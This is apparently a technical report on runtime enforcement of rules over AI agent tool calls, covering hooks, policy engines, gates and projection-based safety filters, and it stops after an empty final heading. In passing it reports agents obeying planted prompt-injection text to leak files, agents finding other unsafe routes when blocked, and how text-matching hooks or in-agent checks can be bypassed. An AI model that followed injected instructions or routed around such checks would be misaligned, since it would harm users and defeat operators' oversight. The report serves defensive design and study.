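# Runtime enforcement of policy constraints on AI agent actions: projection, policy engines and their limits

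## How agents act and where their actions can be checked

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are programs that send email, move money, edit files or run commands. The model chooses each action, and ordinary software carries it out. In runtime enforcement, code outside the model checks each chosen action against a set of rules before it takes effect. Operating systems and databases have used similar checks to guard files and records for decades. Agents are harder to check because the model picks the actions, their order and their number during the task, and the same task can produce a different sequence on every run, as Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy point out in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026).

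In this report, "policy" means a rule, written in prose or code, about which actions are permitted. Reinforcement learning uses the same word for the learned function that picks actions. We call that function a "controller".

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI, works. The software assembles a prompt from the user's task, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request to run a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. If it returns a request, the software runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer.

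Anthropic's documentation for its agent software gives a short example session. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in one file. The model first requests the test command, and the software runs it and returns three failures. The model then requests two files, the code and its tests. In its third output it requests an edit and another test run, which succeeds, and in its fourth it reports that the bug is gone. The session has four model outputs and five tool calls, and each call could have been checked.

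Each tool call leaves two records in the prompt, a request and a result. In Codex, the request contains the tool's name, its arguments and an identifier, and the result has the same identifier. Until the software runs the tool, the request is only text, a proposed action. Committing the action means letting it take effect. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, use the term "candidate action" for an action that the system is about to execute but that a monitor can still block before anything outside changes. They reserve the term for events with outside effects or security consequences, such as sending an email. Other events, such as an incoming message, provide context for judging those actions.

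Commercial agents let programmers intervene at this moment. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run a small program called a hook after the model has produced a tool's parameters and before the call goes ahead. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* follows one case from start to finish. The model requests `rm -rf /tmp/build`, which deletes a directory and everything in it. Claude Code passes the tool name and the command to a script, the script finds the string `rm -rf` and returns a denial with a reason, and Claude Code drops the call and shows the model the reason. For the milder `rm file.txt` the script returns nothing, which does not count as approval: the call simply moves on to the ordinary permission rules. (The script would also return nothing for `rm -r -f`, which does exactly what the forbidden command does. Matching text is a poor way of recognising actions.)

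A check that runs after the tool has finished can raise an alarm or support an audit, but it is too late to stop the action, such as sending an email. Kaptein and colleagues note that some organisations have no alternative, because they rent agents from services that expose logs but offer no way to intercept actions.

### Instructions, permissions and gates

People use the word "guardrail" for several mechanisms that work differently. The easiest to add is an instruction in the prompt, such as "never email customer data without approval". The model receives this instruction as input text, along with the task and any documents the agent has retrieved. The instruction changes how likely the model is to propose a given action, but it doesn't block the action if the model proposes it anyway. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls such instructions "Pretty Please" requests. Anthropic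 says that Claude Code treats the user's instruction files as context, and that anyone who needs to block an action regardless of what the model outputs should write a hook.

When an agent fails to follow an instruction, the failure tends to be hard to notice. *NOMOS* (2026), a paper on compiling written policies into checks on tool calls, describes agents that finish the visible task while breaking the rule, and tools that execute the forbidden call without raising an error.

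Palumbo and colleagues compared instruction with enforcement in a small test. An agent built on GPT-4.1-mini had to summarise a document and email the summary. The document contained planted text telling the agent to send top-secret files to an outside address, an attack called prompt injection. When the prompt told the agent not to leak data, the attack succeeded in all five trials because the model accepted a planted story about a mandatory compliance audit. With a rule enforced outside the model, the attack failed in all five trials, and the agent still completed an ordinary summarise-and-send task every time.

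Five trials with one small model from 2025 are weak evidence of how often a stronger model would fall for the same trick. The same team also ran AgentDojo, a larger benchmark of such attacks. Repeating the user's request in the prompt helped, holding attack success to 14.1%. Enforcing a rule about the origin of the data lowered it to 0.9%, but the agent completed only 62.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 83.7% with prompting alone. Even if a model disobeys an instruction only once in 10,000 calls, the tool still runs that call unless enforcement blocks it, so the case for enforcement does not depend on how often the model fails.

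Permissions fixed in advance can block an action however the model responds to its prompt. For example, an agent whose software refuses every email call cannot send mail through that tool. In Anthropic's scheme, a programmer lists tools, or patterns such as "shell commands that begin with npm", under allow, ask or deny. A deny rule holds even if a hook has approved the call, and even in the mode that otherwise approves nearly everything. However, permissions don't depend on what happened earlier. Kaptein and colleagues write a permission as a function that returns 0 if the type of action is on the agent's list and 1 if it is not, regardless of the arguments or the agent's earlier actions. (This slightly understates what current products can do, since patterns like the npm one do take arguments into account.) An agent with permission to read the customer database and permission to send email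 can leak the database, and removing either permission to prevent this would also block legitimate work.

A gate evaluates each action when the agent proposes it, using the action's arguments and the record of what has happened so far. Kaptein and colleagues treat this as the general case, where a rule can depend on which agent is acting, its path so far, the proposed action, and state shared among all the organisation's agents. A fixed permission is then a special case that ignores most of those inputs. *ActGov* (2026) combines fixed permissions with a gate. It first limits an agent to the tools its task requires, then applies security rules to each call to those tools. A call runs only if it passes both checks.

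Where the gate runs also matters. Many agent frameworks include checks inside the agent's own program. Kaptein and colleagues call these self-regulation, since an agent that can write code could write code that bypasses them. They likewise distinguish an agent that chooses whether to consult the rules from an architecture in which no action executes without passing them. Only the second, which security engineers call complete mediation, supports a guarantee.

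### Inside a gate: two components, four verdicts

A gate combines two roles, the enforcement point and the policy engine. The enforcement point intercepts the proposed action and holds it while the policy engine evaluates the coded rules and returns a verdict. The enforcement point then carries out that verdict. In the deletion example, Claude Code was the enforcement point and the short script was the policy engine.

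FORGE, the monitor that Palumbo and colleagues built, has the same division on a larger scale. Code inserted into the agent framework suspends the call. The monitor then gathers facts about the action, the identity behind it and the earlier events that may have influenced it. A separate engine evaluates the rules against those facts. Since the engine needs only the facts, an organisation can connect an existing one, such as Open Policy Agent, to several enforcement points.

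There are four possible verdicts. *Allow* lets the action commit as proposed. *Block* stops it, and the agent receives a refusal in place of the tool's result. According to Anthropic, Claude then typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. *Replace* substitutes a different action. For example, a hook in Claude Code can modify a tool call before it runs, and FORGE can add a credential to an outgoing web request.

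The fourth verdict is to *ask a human*. The enforcement point holds the action until somebody allows, blocks or changes it. In Anthropic's scheme, an "ask" rule sends the call out for confirmation, but in a mode meant for unattended agents the same rule denies the call because nobody is there to answer. Kaptein and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that sending every consequential action to a person solves the problem: a fleet of agents generates more requests than people can read, a reviewer under time pressure may approve by reflex, and the steps that led to the request may already contain the violation. Designers still need a rule for when to ask and what to show the reviewer.

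### An assistant with email and payments

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works with an assistant that has an email tool and a payment tool and is subject to three rules. In a slightly adapted form they are:

- P1: never email personal data to a recipient who is not on the user's approved list.
- P2: never let the total paid to one recipient in a day exceed 500 dollars.
- P3: after the user revokes access, send nothing further, neither email nor money.

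Suppose the approved list contains only the user's accountant, and the assistant has already paid a plumber 300 dollars today. Each row below is a separate proposal from that starting point.

| Proposed action | Access revoked? | Status | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Email the user's passport number to the accountant | No | Permitted | The accountant is on the list |
| Email the user's passport number to a hotel | No | Forbidden by P1 | The hotel is not on the list |
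| Email the hotel to ask whether it has parking | No | Permitted | No personal data |
| Pay the plumber 150 dollars | No | Permitted | The day's total would be 450 |
| Pay the plumber 250 dollars | No | Forbidden by P2 | The day's total would be 550 |
| Pay an electrician 250 dollars | No | Permitted | Each recipient has a separate total |
| Email "thank you" to the accountant | Yes | Forbidden by P3 | Access has ended |
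| Pay the electrician 5 dollars | Yes | Forbidden by P3 | Access has ended |

The 250-dollar payment to the plumber would have been allowed first thing in the morning, so the call alone doesn't show that it is forbidden. A gate for P2 therefore has to keep a running total for each recipient and day, taking the date from a trusted clock and not from the agent. A gate for P3 has to store only whether permission has been revoked, which takes a single bit, and code can test both rules exactly.

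P1 is harder to check. A gate can easily look up a recipient on a list, but whether a message contains personal data depends on what the message means. A passport number clearly counts, while "The guest in room 12 can't have nuts" is less clear. For conditions like this, a gate has to rely on a judge, a model that estimates whether the condition holds. Ray's definition of a judge allows for error by including a rate of false alarms and a rate of misses.

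### What the rules permit at a given moment

Write *s* for the present state (the approved list, today's date) and *h* for the history (the actions committed so far, along with events such as a revocation). The policy-feasible set is then

*F*(*s*, *h*) = { *a* : committing *a* in state *s* after history *h* breaks no rule }.

After 300 dollars in payments to the plumber, this set contains further payments of up to 200 dollars to the plumber and up to 500 dollars to the electrician. Each payment shrinks the set, and the allowance resets at midnight. A revocation removes all emails and payments from the set at once. P1, P2 and P3 forbid actions but never require one, so doing nothing is always in the set and the gate can always block an action.

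Kaptein and colleagues use a graded version in which each rule *j* returns the probability π_*j* that the proposed action would break it, and the policy engine combines these into 1 − ∏(1 − π_*j*). They interpret the result as the probability that at least one rule is broken, which is exactly right only if the violations are independent. For P2 and P3 every π_*j* is 0 or 1, so grading makes no difference, and with those two rules alone the score is 0 for the actions in *F* and 1 for all others. For P1 somebody has to choose a threshold, and the gate then uses an estimate of the feasible set.

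Ray defines two desirable properties of a gate. A gate is *sound* if it never lets a sequence of committed actions break the policy, whatever the agent proposes. It is *transparent* if it never alters a sequence of proposals that complies with the policy. Either is trivial to achieve alone, since a gate that blocks everything is sound and one that allows everything is transparent. A gate that compares each payment separately with the 500-dollar limit is unsound for P2, because it lets 300 and then 250 dollars go to the plumber. A gate that caps the total at 400 dollars is sound but not transparent, because it blocks 300 followed by 150, which P2 allows.

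Transparency protects only sequences of proposals that comply throughout. A gate that permanently shut the assistant down after one forbidden proposal would therefore satisfy both definitions, even though it would also block later actions that complied. Ray's separate measure of utility loss covers this case because it is the probability that the gate alters a proposed action, given that the action itself complied.

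Both definitions are useful because they cover every possible sequence of proposals and don't depend on the model's behavior. A sound gate stays sound even if the model is careless or an attacker has taken control of it through a planted document. The definitions do require that every action reaches the gate and that the gate's facts are true. If a judge makes mistakes, neither property holds for P1, because each miss can let a violation through and each false alarm can stop a harmless email.

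Suppose the assistant proposes paying the plumber 250 dollars when 200 remain under the cap. The gate could refuse, or it could pay 200, the closest permitted amount. Choosing the closest permitted action is called projection. But the user may not want a part payment, and it is not obvious what "closest" would mean for the email with the passport number. Keeping an agent within its rules also doesn't ensure that it completes the task. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and reports one in which blocking 94% of unsafe actions still left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and correct in most settings, because the agents found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues caution that this is a single study and needs replication. The remaining questions are how a gate should find a permitted action when the proposed one is forbidden, and what anyone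 can promise about the result.

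## Projection in continuous control

Projection is easiest to define for machines whose actions are lists of numbers, such as the thrust of each rotor on a drone or the torque at each joint of a robot arm. The distance between two such actions is ordinary geometric distance, so "the closest permitted action" has a definite meaning, which it lacks for tool calls. In control engineering, software that replaces a forbidden action with the closest permitted one is called a safety filter.

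### The closest permitted action

Let *a* be the proposed action and *u* the action that the filter commits. Projection finds *u* by solving

minimise ½‖*u* − *a*‖² subject to *u* ∈ *F*(*s*, *h*),

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector and the ½ only tidies the algebra. In most control problems the state already includes whatever matters from the past, such as a vehicle's speed, so *F* depends on *s* alone. If *a* is permitted, the smallest possible distance is zero and the filter returns *a* unchanged. Otherwise it returns a point on the boundary of *F*.

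For a single linear rule, *g*·*u* ≤ *c*, the answer takes a few arithmetic operations. Suppose *a* breaks the rule. The shortest route from *a* to the boundary runs perpendicular to it, which is the direction of *g*, so *u* = *a* − λ*g* for some number λ. Since *u* lies on the boundary, *g*·*u* = *c*. Substituting one equation into the other gives

λ = (*g*·*a* − *c*) / (*g*·*g*).

For a permitted proposal this fraction is zero or negative, so replacing it with max(0, λ) covers both cases.

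If a rule limits the sum of two forces to 2, written *a*₁ + *a*₂ ≤ 2, then *g* = (1, 1) and *g*·*g* = 2. The proposal (3, 1) exceeds the limit by 2, so λ = 1 and the filter commits (2, 0). The proposal (4, 2) exceeds it by 4, so λ = 2 and the filter again commits (2, 0).

The result depends on how the designer measures distance. If changes to the first force are more disruptive, the designer might multiply the squared change in that force by four, which makes (2.6, −0.6) the closest permitted action to (3, 1). Both answers satisfy the rule. An action *u* is safe because it lies in *F*, and the distance measure only determines which member of *F* the filter selects.

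Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, used the one-rule formula to keep a controller within limits while it learned by trial and error. Each rule limited one measured quantity, such as the temperature in a data centre. A small neural network used the state to estimate *g*, the effect of each part of the action on that quantity one step later, and *c* was how far the quantity was below its limit. They trained this network on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task before the controller began to learn, and implemented the correction in three lines of code.

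The formula assumes that the action needs correcting for at most one rule at a time. With several rules, the method computes λ for each and corrects only for the largest. Suppose the rules are *u*₁ ≤ 1 and *u*₂ ≤ 1 and the proposal is (3, 2). The two values of λ are 2 and 1, so the method returns (1, 2), which still breaks the second rule. The true projection is (1, 1), which a general solver for quadratic programs (problems with a squared objective and linear constraints) would find. Dalal and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable for a machine avoiding obstacles, because usually only one obstacle is closest. Where two walls meet, they suggest a single rule on the distance to the nearer wall.

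The filtered controller broke no constraints in ten training runs on each of four simulated tasks, two with a ball steered by its velocity and two with a spaceship steered by its engines. The usual alternative, penalising an unfiltered controller for coming near the boundary, resulted in violations in a significant share of episodes at every margin tested. In the spaceship tasks, only the filtered controller learned to reach the target.

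### What the guarantee depends on

Projection is sound if the filter has the right *F* and *F* is not empty. The filter then commits only members of *F*, which break no rule.

The filter needs accurate information about the state. If a sensor reports that a wall is two metres away when it is one metre away, the filter projects onto the wrong set. The ball experiments did not test this requirement, because the filter had the ball's exact position and only the target's position was noisy.

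The model of the constraint also has to be accurate. If the true limit in the example were 1.2*a*₁ + *a*₂ ≤ 2, the supposedly safe action (2, 0) would violate it, giving a value of 2.4. Average prediction accuracy is a poor guide to how well the filter works. When Dalal and colleagues generated training data by repeating one random action throughout each episode, the network's predictions improved but the filter got worse, which they attributed to reduced exploration in the data.

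Engineers usually deal with model error by assuming a bound on it. The filter in *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) uses an approximate model of a drone and a bounded set of possible errors, and accepts an action only if it is safe for every error in that set. The guarantee therefore holds only if the real error stays within the set. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions for a weaker guarantee, under which a disturbed system may leave the original safe set but stays inside a somewhat larger one.

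Next, *F* must not be empty. The email and payment assistant could always do nothing, which broke none of its three rules. A moving vehicle lacks that option because it keeps rolling if the controller does nothing. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, point out that a filter's optimisation problem can have no solution when the safety rule conflicts with the machine's limits, for instance by requiring harder braking than the brakes can deliver. The designer then needs a fallback action, and the projection argument does not establish whether that action is safe.

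Convexity determines whether every proposed action has a unique closest permitted action. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its members stays inside it. Suppose an obstacle lies straight ahead and the permitted steering values are −1 or less and 1 or more. A proposal of 0 then has two closest permitted values, −1 and 1. A proposal of 0.01 becomes 1 and a proposal of −0.01 becomes −1, so a tiny change in the controller's output can reverse the steering direction. Either swerve is safe on its own, but the resulting behaviour may still be unwanted.

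Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, assume a convex safe set. They call this assumption mild because engineers commonly replace a complicated safe set with a convex one that fits inside it. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, likewise note that the true set can be complex and non-convex and may require such an inner approximation. The filter remains sound but becomes less transparent, because it changes safe actions that fall outside the smaller set. For example, if −2 is safe but the designer keeps only values of 1 and above, the filter changes a proposed −2 to 1.

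### Keeping a permitted action available

A filter that meets all these conditions now can still run out of permitted actions later. For example, suppose a vehicle at position 9 is moving at speed 4 toward a wall at position 10, and the rule is to stay at or below 10. In each step, the vehicle can reduce its speed by at most 1, and it then moves forward by its new speed. Full braking reduces its speed to 3 and takes it to position 12, so it has no permitted action left, even though it has obeyed the rule at every moment so far.

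The error occurred at an earlier step. A vehicle at whole-number speed *v* that brakes fully travels (*v* − 1) + (*v* − 2) + … + 1 = *v*(*v* − 1)/2 before it stops, or 6 at speed 4. Suppose it starts at position 1 with speed 4, and the controller proposes holding that speed at every step. The table compares a filter that checks only the next position with one that also requires room to stop.

| Step | Checks next position only | Also requires room to stop |
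| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | position 1, speed 4 | position 1, speed 4 |
| 1 | position 5, speed 4 | position 4.75, speed 3.75 |
| 2 | position 9, speed 4 | position 7.5, speed 2.75 |
| 3 | no permitted action | position 9.25, speed 1.75 |
| 4 | | position 10, speed 0.75 |
| 5 | | position 10, speed 0 |

At the first step, a small correction of 0.25 is enough. One step later, at position 5 and speed 4, the vehicle would reach position 11 even with full braking.

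The states with room to stop form a controlled-invariant set, meaning that from every state in the set, some available action keeps the system inside it. Gros and colleagues distinguish the rule that must hold now from the set of actions after which safety is still guaranteed at all later times. A filter should project onto that set of actions. If the system starts inside the invariant set and each action taken keeps it there, then by induction a permitted action exists at every step.

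Dalal and colleagues used a simpler substitute in the spaceship and ball experiments, setting the limits slightly inside the true ones. In the ball task, the filter started correcting at 0.1 and 0.9, while the real boundaries were 0 and 1. This left room for inertia and worked in their tasks. A fixed margin suits the braking vehicle less well, because the vehicle needs a margin of 6 units at speed 4 but only 1 at speed 2.

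For complicated machines, computing an invariant set can be prohibitively hard. One alternative is the predictive filter that Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues use. At each step, it searches for a sequence of actions that starts as close as possible to what the controller proposes and brings the system to a small region where a known backup controller can keep it safe. The filter applies only the first action, then searches again. If a sequence exists at one step, the rest of that sequence followed by the backup controller is a solution at the next, so the search always has at least one solution. This method requires more computation while the machine is running.

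Control barrier functions build the look-ahead into a condition on the present moment. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the standard definition. Take a smooth function *b*(*s*) that is zero or positive in the safe states and negative elsewhere. In its simplest form, the condition is that every state offers some available action for which

rate of change of *b* ≥ −*k* *b*(*s*),

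where *k* is a positive number called the gain. Far from the boundary, *b* is large and may fall quickly. At the boundary it may not fall at all. A quantity that obeys this inequality stays at or above *b*(0)e^(−*kt*), where *b*(0) is its starting value and *t* the time elapsed, so if it starts positive it never becomes negative.

Suppose a controller directly sets the speed *u* of a cart at position *x*, with a wall at 10. Let *b* be the remaining distance, 10 − *x*. This distance shrinks at rate *u*, so the condition becomes *u* ≤ *k*(10 − *x*). With *k* = 0.5, the cart may move at up to 5 at position 0, at up to 1 at position 8, and not at all towards the wall at position 10. The condition is linear in *u*, so the closed-form projection applies directly. A vehicle that can only brake and accelerate needs a barrier that includes its speed, because braking affects the distance only by changing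 the speed. An early proof in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) used functions that grow to infinity at the boundary. Such a function stays finite at every finite time, so the system never reaches the boundary.

The definition of a barrier function requires a suitable action in every state, but engineers can easily write down a function without checking that the machine can always take such an action. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues list this problem among the drawbacks of barrier functions, which do not by themselves keep an action within the machine's limits. For linear systems, Mousavi and colleagues derive tests that certify a region in which the filter always has a solution, and identify conflicts that no choice of gain can remove.

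### Action aliasing

In the earlier example, projection maps (3, 1), (4, 2) and every other proposal of the form (2 + *t*, *t*) with *t* above zero to (2, 0). Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. For any convex set, all the forbidden actions that lie straight out from a boundary point project onto that point. The effect is stronger at a corner. With the rules *u*₁ ≤ 1 and *u*₂ ≤ 1, every proposal in which both numbers exceed 1 becomes (1, 1).

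Aliasing does not reduce safety, but it removes information that a controller needs for learning. Reinforcement learning improves a controller by comparing the rewards that follow different actions. If (3, 1) and (4, 2) lead to the same committed action, they lead to the same distribution of next states and rewards, so the rewards provide no basis for ranking one above the other.

When a proposal is forbidden, the derivative of the projection is zero in the direction perpendicular to the boundary. For the rule *a*₁ + *a*₂ ≤ 2, a small change (*d*₁, *d*₂) in a forbidden proposal changes the committed action by ((*d*₁ − *d*₂)/2, (*d*₂ − *d*₁)/2), so a change in the direction (−1, −1), straight towards the permitted set, has no effect. Suppose the best action is (0.5, 0.5), inside the permitted set, and reward falls with distance from it. A controller that starts by proposing (3, 1) can improve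 by moving parallel to the boundary until it proposes (2, 2). The filter then commits (1, 1). To improve further, the controller would have to move inward, but learning stops at (1, 1) because small inward steps don't change the committed action.

### Filter in the environment or in the controller

During training, a designer can make the filter part of the environment or part of the controller. If it is part of the environment, the learning algorithm treats it as part of the unknown world, recording the proposed action before filtering and observing what follows. If it is part of the controller, the projection becomes the controller's last layer, and the algorithm differentiates through it. Markgraf and colleagues compare the two arrangements mathematically and in experiments.

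They first prove that both arrangements have the same best achievable reward. Both follow the same steps: a state leads to a proposal, the proposal to a permitted action, and that action to the next state. Any controller that outputs permitted actions also has a counterpart in the other arrangement, because the filter does not change permitted actions.

The equivalence is stronger for one family of algorithms. Many algorithms train a second network, the critic, to estimate future reward. If the controller samples its action from a distribution and the critic estimates only the value of states, then both arrangements, starting from the same parameters, produce identical updates at every training step and end with the same controller.

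The two arrangements differ when the controller is deterministic and the critic evaluates actions as well as states. With the filter in the environment, an exact critic assigns equal value to all proposals that the filter maps to the same action, so its slope is zero in the direction that leads back to the permitted set. With the filter in the controller, the critic evaluates only permitted actions, but the derivative of the projection cancels the same component of the update. Markgraf and colleagues observe that this cancellation always happens, while the flat critic is a problem only to the extent that the critic is accurate. An imperfect critic may slope slightly where the true value is flat, and that error can help the controller learn.

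Three remedies use the distance between the proposed and the committed action. When the filter is in the environment, the usual remedy subtracts a penalty *w*‖*a* − *u*‖² from the reward, where *w* is a weight. With *w* = 1, the penalty is 2 for proposing (3, 1) and 8 for proposing (4, 2), so the algorithm can distinguish them again. When the filter is in the controller, designers can add the same distance to the loss that the controller's update minimises. This distance loss reflects only the present step and moves proposals only as far as the boundary. Markgraf and colleagues instead propose a second critic that estimates the sum of future penalties and can guide the controller into the interior.

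The four test tasks were balancing a pendulum, balancing a simulated four-rotor drone, steering a point around three obstacles to a goal, and running a battery and heat pump in a building. The table gives mean rewards for controllers that output one definite action. Values closer to zero are better, and each remedy's result is for the best of four weights.

| Task | Filter in environment | with reward penalty | Filter in controller | with distance loss | with penalty critic |
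| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, the filter in the controller did clearly worse in three of the four tasks, partly because several training runs never converged. Adding a remedy let it match or beat the other arrangement in all four tasks, but training took about 4 to 12 times as long. Each setting had seven training runs, and results varied widely, with standard deviations near 20 points in the navigation task. Choosing the best weight after seeing the results also biases the comparison in the remedies' favor.

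Fewer corrections did not always mean better performance. In the quadrotor task, the filter in the environment made an average of 194 corrections, and a penalty of weight 2 lowered that to 46 while the reward rose. In the building task, a penalty of weight 1 eliminated corrections, but the reward fell from −16.1 to −23.1. Markgraf and colleagues explain the differences by whether behaving safely also helps complete the task. Keeping a pendulum balanced also keeps it safe, but the shortest path to a goal passes close to the obstacles. In the navigation task, a heavy penalty on a controller that samples its actions raised the average number of corrections from 57 to 100 and lowered the reward from −19.5 to −56.1.

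### Adding the filter only at deployment

Designers can also train a controller without a filter and add one at deployment, much as an organisation might buy a language model and place it behind its own gate. If the filter meets the conditions above, the system is as safe as one trained with the filter, because soundness does not depend on how the controller was trained. It may still perform differently.

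Gros and colleagues show why projecting the best unfiltered action need not give the best permitted one. Suppose the task's cost is 4(*u*₁ − 3)² + (*u*₂ − 1)², which is lowest at (3, 1). Under the rule *u*₁ + *u*₂ ≤ 2, projection gives (2, 0), at a cost of 5, but the best permitted action is (2.6, −0.6), at a cost of 3.2. The two differ because projection minimises ordinary distance, which weights both forces equally, while the task's cost weights squared deviations in *u*₁ four times as heavily. When the algorithm has learned an estimate of each action's long-run cost, Gros and colleagues recommend minimising that estimate over the safe set instead of projecting. How much reward plain projection loses depends on the problem, and they did not measure it.

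Algorithms that adjust the controller by following a gradient can be corrected to account for the filter. If the controller outputs a single action, the update has to include the derivative of the projection. If it samples an action, the update should combine the probability of the raw sample with the value of the projected action. These corrections give the right gradient on average, but they do not remove aliasing, because the right gradient is zero in the direction perpendicular to the boundary.

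The mismatch also occurs on real hardware. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues flew a small Crazyflie drone along a reference path with constraints on its motion. A controller trained without the filter tracked the path poorly once the filter was on. A common symptom in such cases is chattering, where the controller repeatedly issues commands that would cross a limit, the filter repeatedly corrects them, and the machine oscillates. A controller trained with the filter flew more smoothly and followed the path better.

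They had the filter correct actions during training, added a penalty to the reward for the squared size of each correction, and started episodes only in states from which the filter could find a safe sequence of actions. They report faster learning, no violations during training, better final performance and less chattering. However, a controller trained this way may depend on its filter and perform badly without it.

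*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Nguyen et al., 2025) proves that training with a filter need not reduce performance in the long run. The theorem assumes a "perfect" filter, which replaces an action only if it would take the system out of the largest possible invariant set, and always substitutes one that keeps the system inside. If training starts inside that set, the system stays there whatever learning algorithm is used. If a controller comes within some margin of the best reward in the filtered environment, it is within the same margin of the best safe controller when deployed with the same filter. In simulated tests on the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, training with a filter produced no violations, and final performance matched or exceeded that of unfiltered controllers.

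The theorem is compatible with aliasing because it describes what a nearly optimal controller achieves, without guaranteeing that an algorithm will find one. Its conditions are also demanding, since the designer must know the largest invariant set and neither the environment nor the filter may change over time. If an operator tightens the rules after training, a suitably updated filter can still keep the system safe, but the performance result no longer applies.

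Neither condition in the definition of a perfect filter involves distance. A filter that replaced every forbidden action in a given state with the same permitted one would qualify. The theorem therefore covers substitution in general, even where there is no way to tell which permitted action is closest.

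## Replacing a forbidden tool call with a permitted one

The arguments of a tool call can be numbers, choices from a list or free text. Geometric distance applies only to the numbers, so for the other two, somebody has to decide which permitted call counts as closest.

### Numbers, lists and text

When a rule limits a single number, projection is the same as clipping. The gate lowers the number to the limit and leaves the rest of the call unchanged. Any distance measure that grows with the size of the change gives the same result, so the designer doesn't have to choose weights.

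*Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (Sun, 2026) caps the share of decision authority that a lead agent hands to a specialist sub-agent. The share runs from 0, where the sub-agent only makes a recommendation, to 1, where it acts without review. In a hospital example, the share may not exceed 0.70 for a patient whose severity score is above 20, so a proposed share of 0.9 becomes 0.7, while 0.5 stays the same. The cap is 0.80 for an investment portfolio in a volatile market and 0.60 for a student who has just given three wrong answers in a row. Sun presents a plan for testing the method but no results.

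Clipping the share of authority fixes only violations of the rule about that share. In the hospital example, a recommendation is also unsafe if it conflicts with a documented drug allergy, and lowering the share doesn't change the drug. Shares between 0 and 1 raise another difficulty, because Sun defines them as a blend of the sub-agent's action and a baseline action. That works for portfolios, which can be combined into another portfolio, but a blend of two drugs may not be a treatment.

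The options in a list have no built-in distance between them. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) discusses a shop that allows refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card on the customer's account. Suppose a customer who paid by credit card asks for a refund to PayPal. If the designer measures distance by counting changed arguments, the credit card and the gift card are equally close to PayPal. A designer who cares about where the customer can spend the money would rank the credit card closer, while one who cares about how soon they can spend it might prefer the gift card.

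*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) defines a finite set of candidate edits and a test for whether an edit preserves the user's intent. The software tries the candidates in order until it can prove that the policy permits one, so it chooses by order instead of by distance. In the paper's example, an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and the agent proposes spending 70. The software may reduce this to 40, but only if the task allows a smaller amount.

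They tried the search on 1,613 denied calls from simulated customer-service conversations. An argument value had caused the denial in 252 of them, and the software found a provably permitted edit for 88 of those. Most of these edits (64) sent a refund to the original payment method. The other 1,361 calls needed a different tool, an earlier step, the customer's approval, or no call at all, so changing arguments could have repaired at most 16% of the denials. The search ran after the conversations had ended, so no agent received a repaired call.

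Free text is harder still. Suppose the assistant proposes emailing the user's passport number to a hotel, which P1 forbids. If distance is the number of changed characters, altering one digit is a smaller edit than deleting the whole number. The edited email might no longer contain the user's personal data, but it would give the hotel a false passport number. Small edits to text can also have large effects. Adding one space to `rm -rf /tmp/build` gives `rm -rf / tmp/build`, a request to delete the entire file system.

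### A 900-dollar payment under a 500-dollar cap

Suppose the email and payment assistant receives a 900-dollar invoice from an electrician the user has not yet paid today, and proposes paying it in full. P2 caps payments to one recipient at 500 dollars a day. The gate could instead pay 500 dollars, pay 500 now and 400 tomorrow, ask the user for approval, or do nothing.

The table shows four measures of how far each option is from the proposal. The first column gives the geometric distance from the proposal, which is the point (900, 0) when plotted as dollars paid today and tomorrow. The second compares the total the electrician receives over the two days, assuming the user has not yet answered any request for approval. The third counts decisions the software makes for the user, such as the size of a part payment or leaving the bill unpaid. The fourth counts payments and messages that nobody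 requested.

| Replacement | Geometric distance | Difference in total | Decisions made for the user | Unrequested actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay 500 | 400 | 400 | 1 | 1 |
| Pay 500 now, 400 tomorrow | 566 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Ask for approval | 900 | 900 | 0 | 1 |
| Do nothing | 900 | 900 | 1 | 0 |

Each option is nearest in exactly one column, and each has different consequences for the people involved. If the gate pays 500, the electrician gets a partial payment with no explanation and may charge a late fee on the rest, while the user may think the bill is settled.

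If the gate splits the payment, the electrician gets the full amount a day late. But if the user set the cap to limit losses from fake invoices, splitting the payment defeats the cap's purpose, because a fraudster would also collect the full 900. The gate would also have to check the second payment again the next day, since P3 forbids it if the user revokes access overnight.

Asking for approval leaves the decision with the user and delays the payment until they answer. But their approval doesn't make a 900-dollar payment comply with P2, so unless they also have the authority to raise the cap, they can only choose among the other options. If the agent does nothing, no money moves, but the electrician goes unpaid and the user may not find out until a reminder arrives.

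Projection can't settle which column to use. That depends on why the user set the cap and what they have agreed with the electrician.

### What substitution adds

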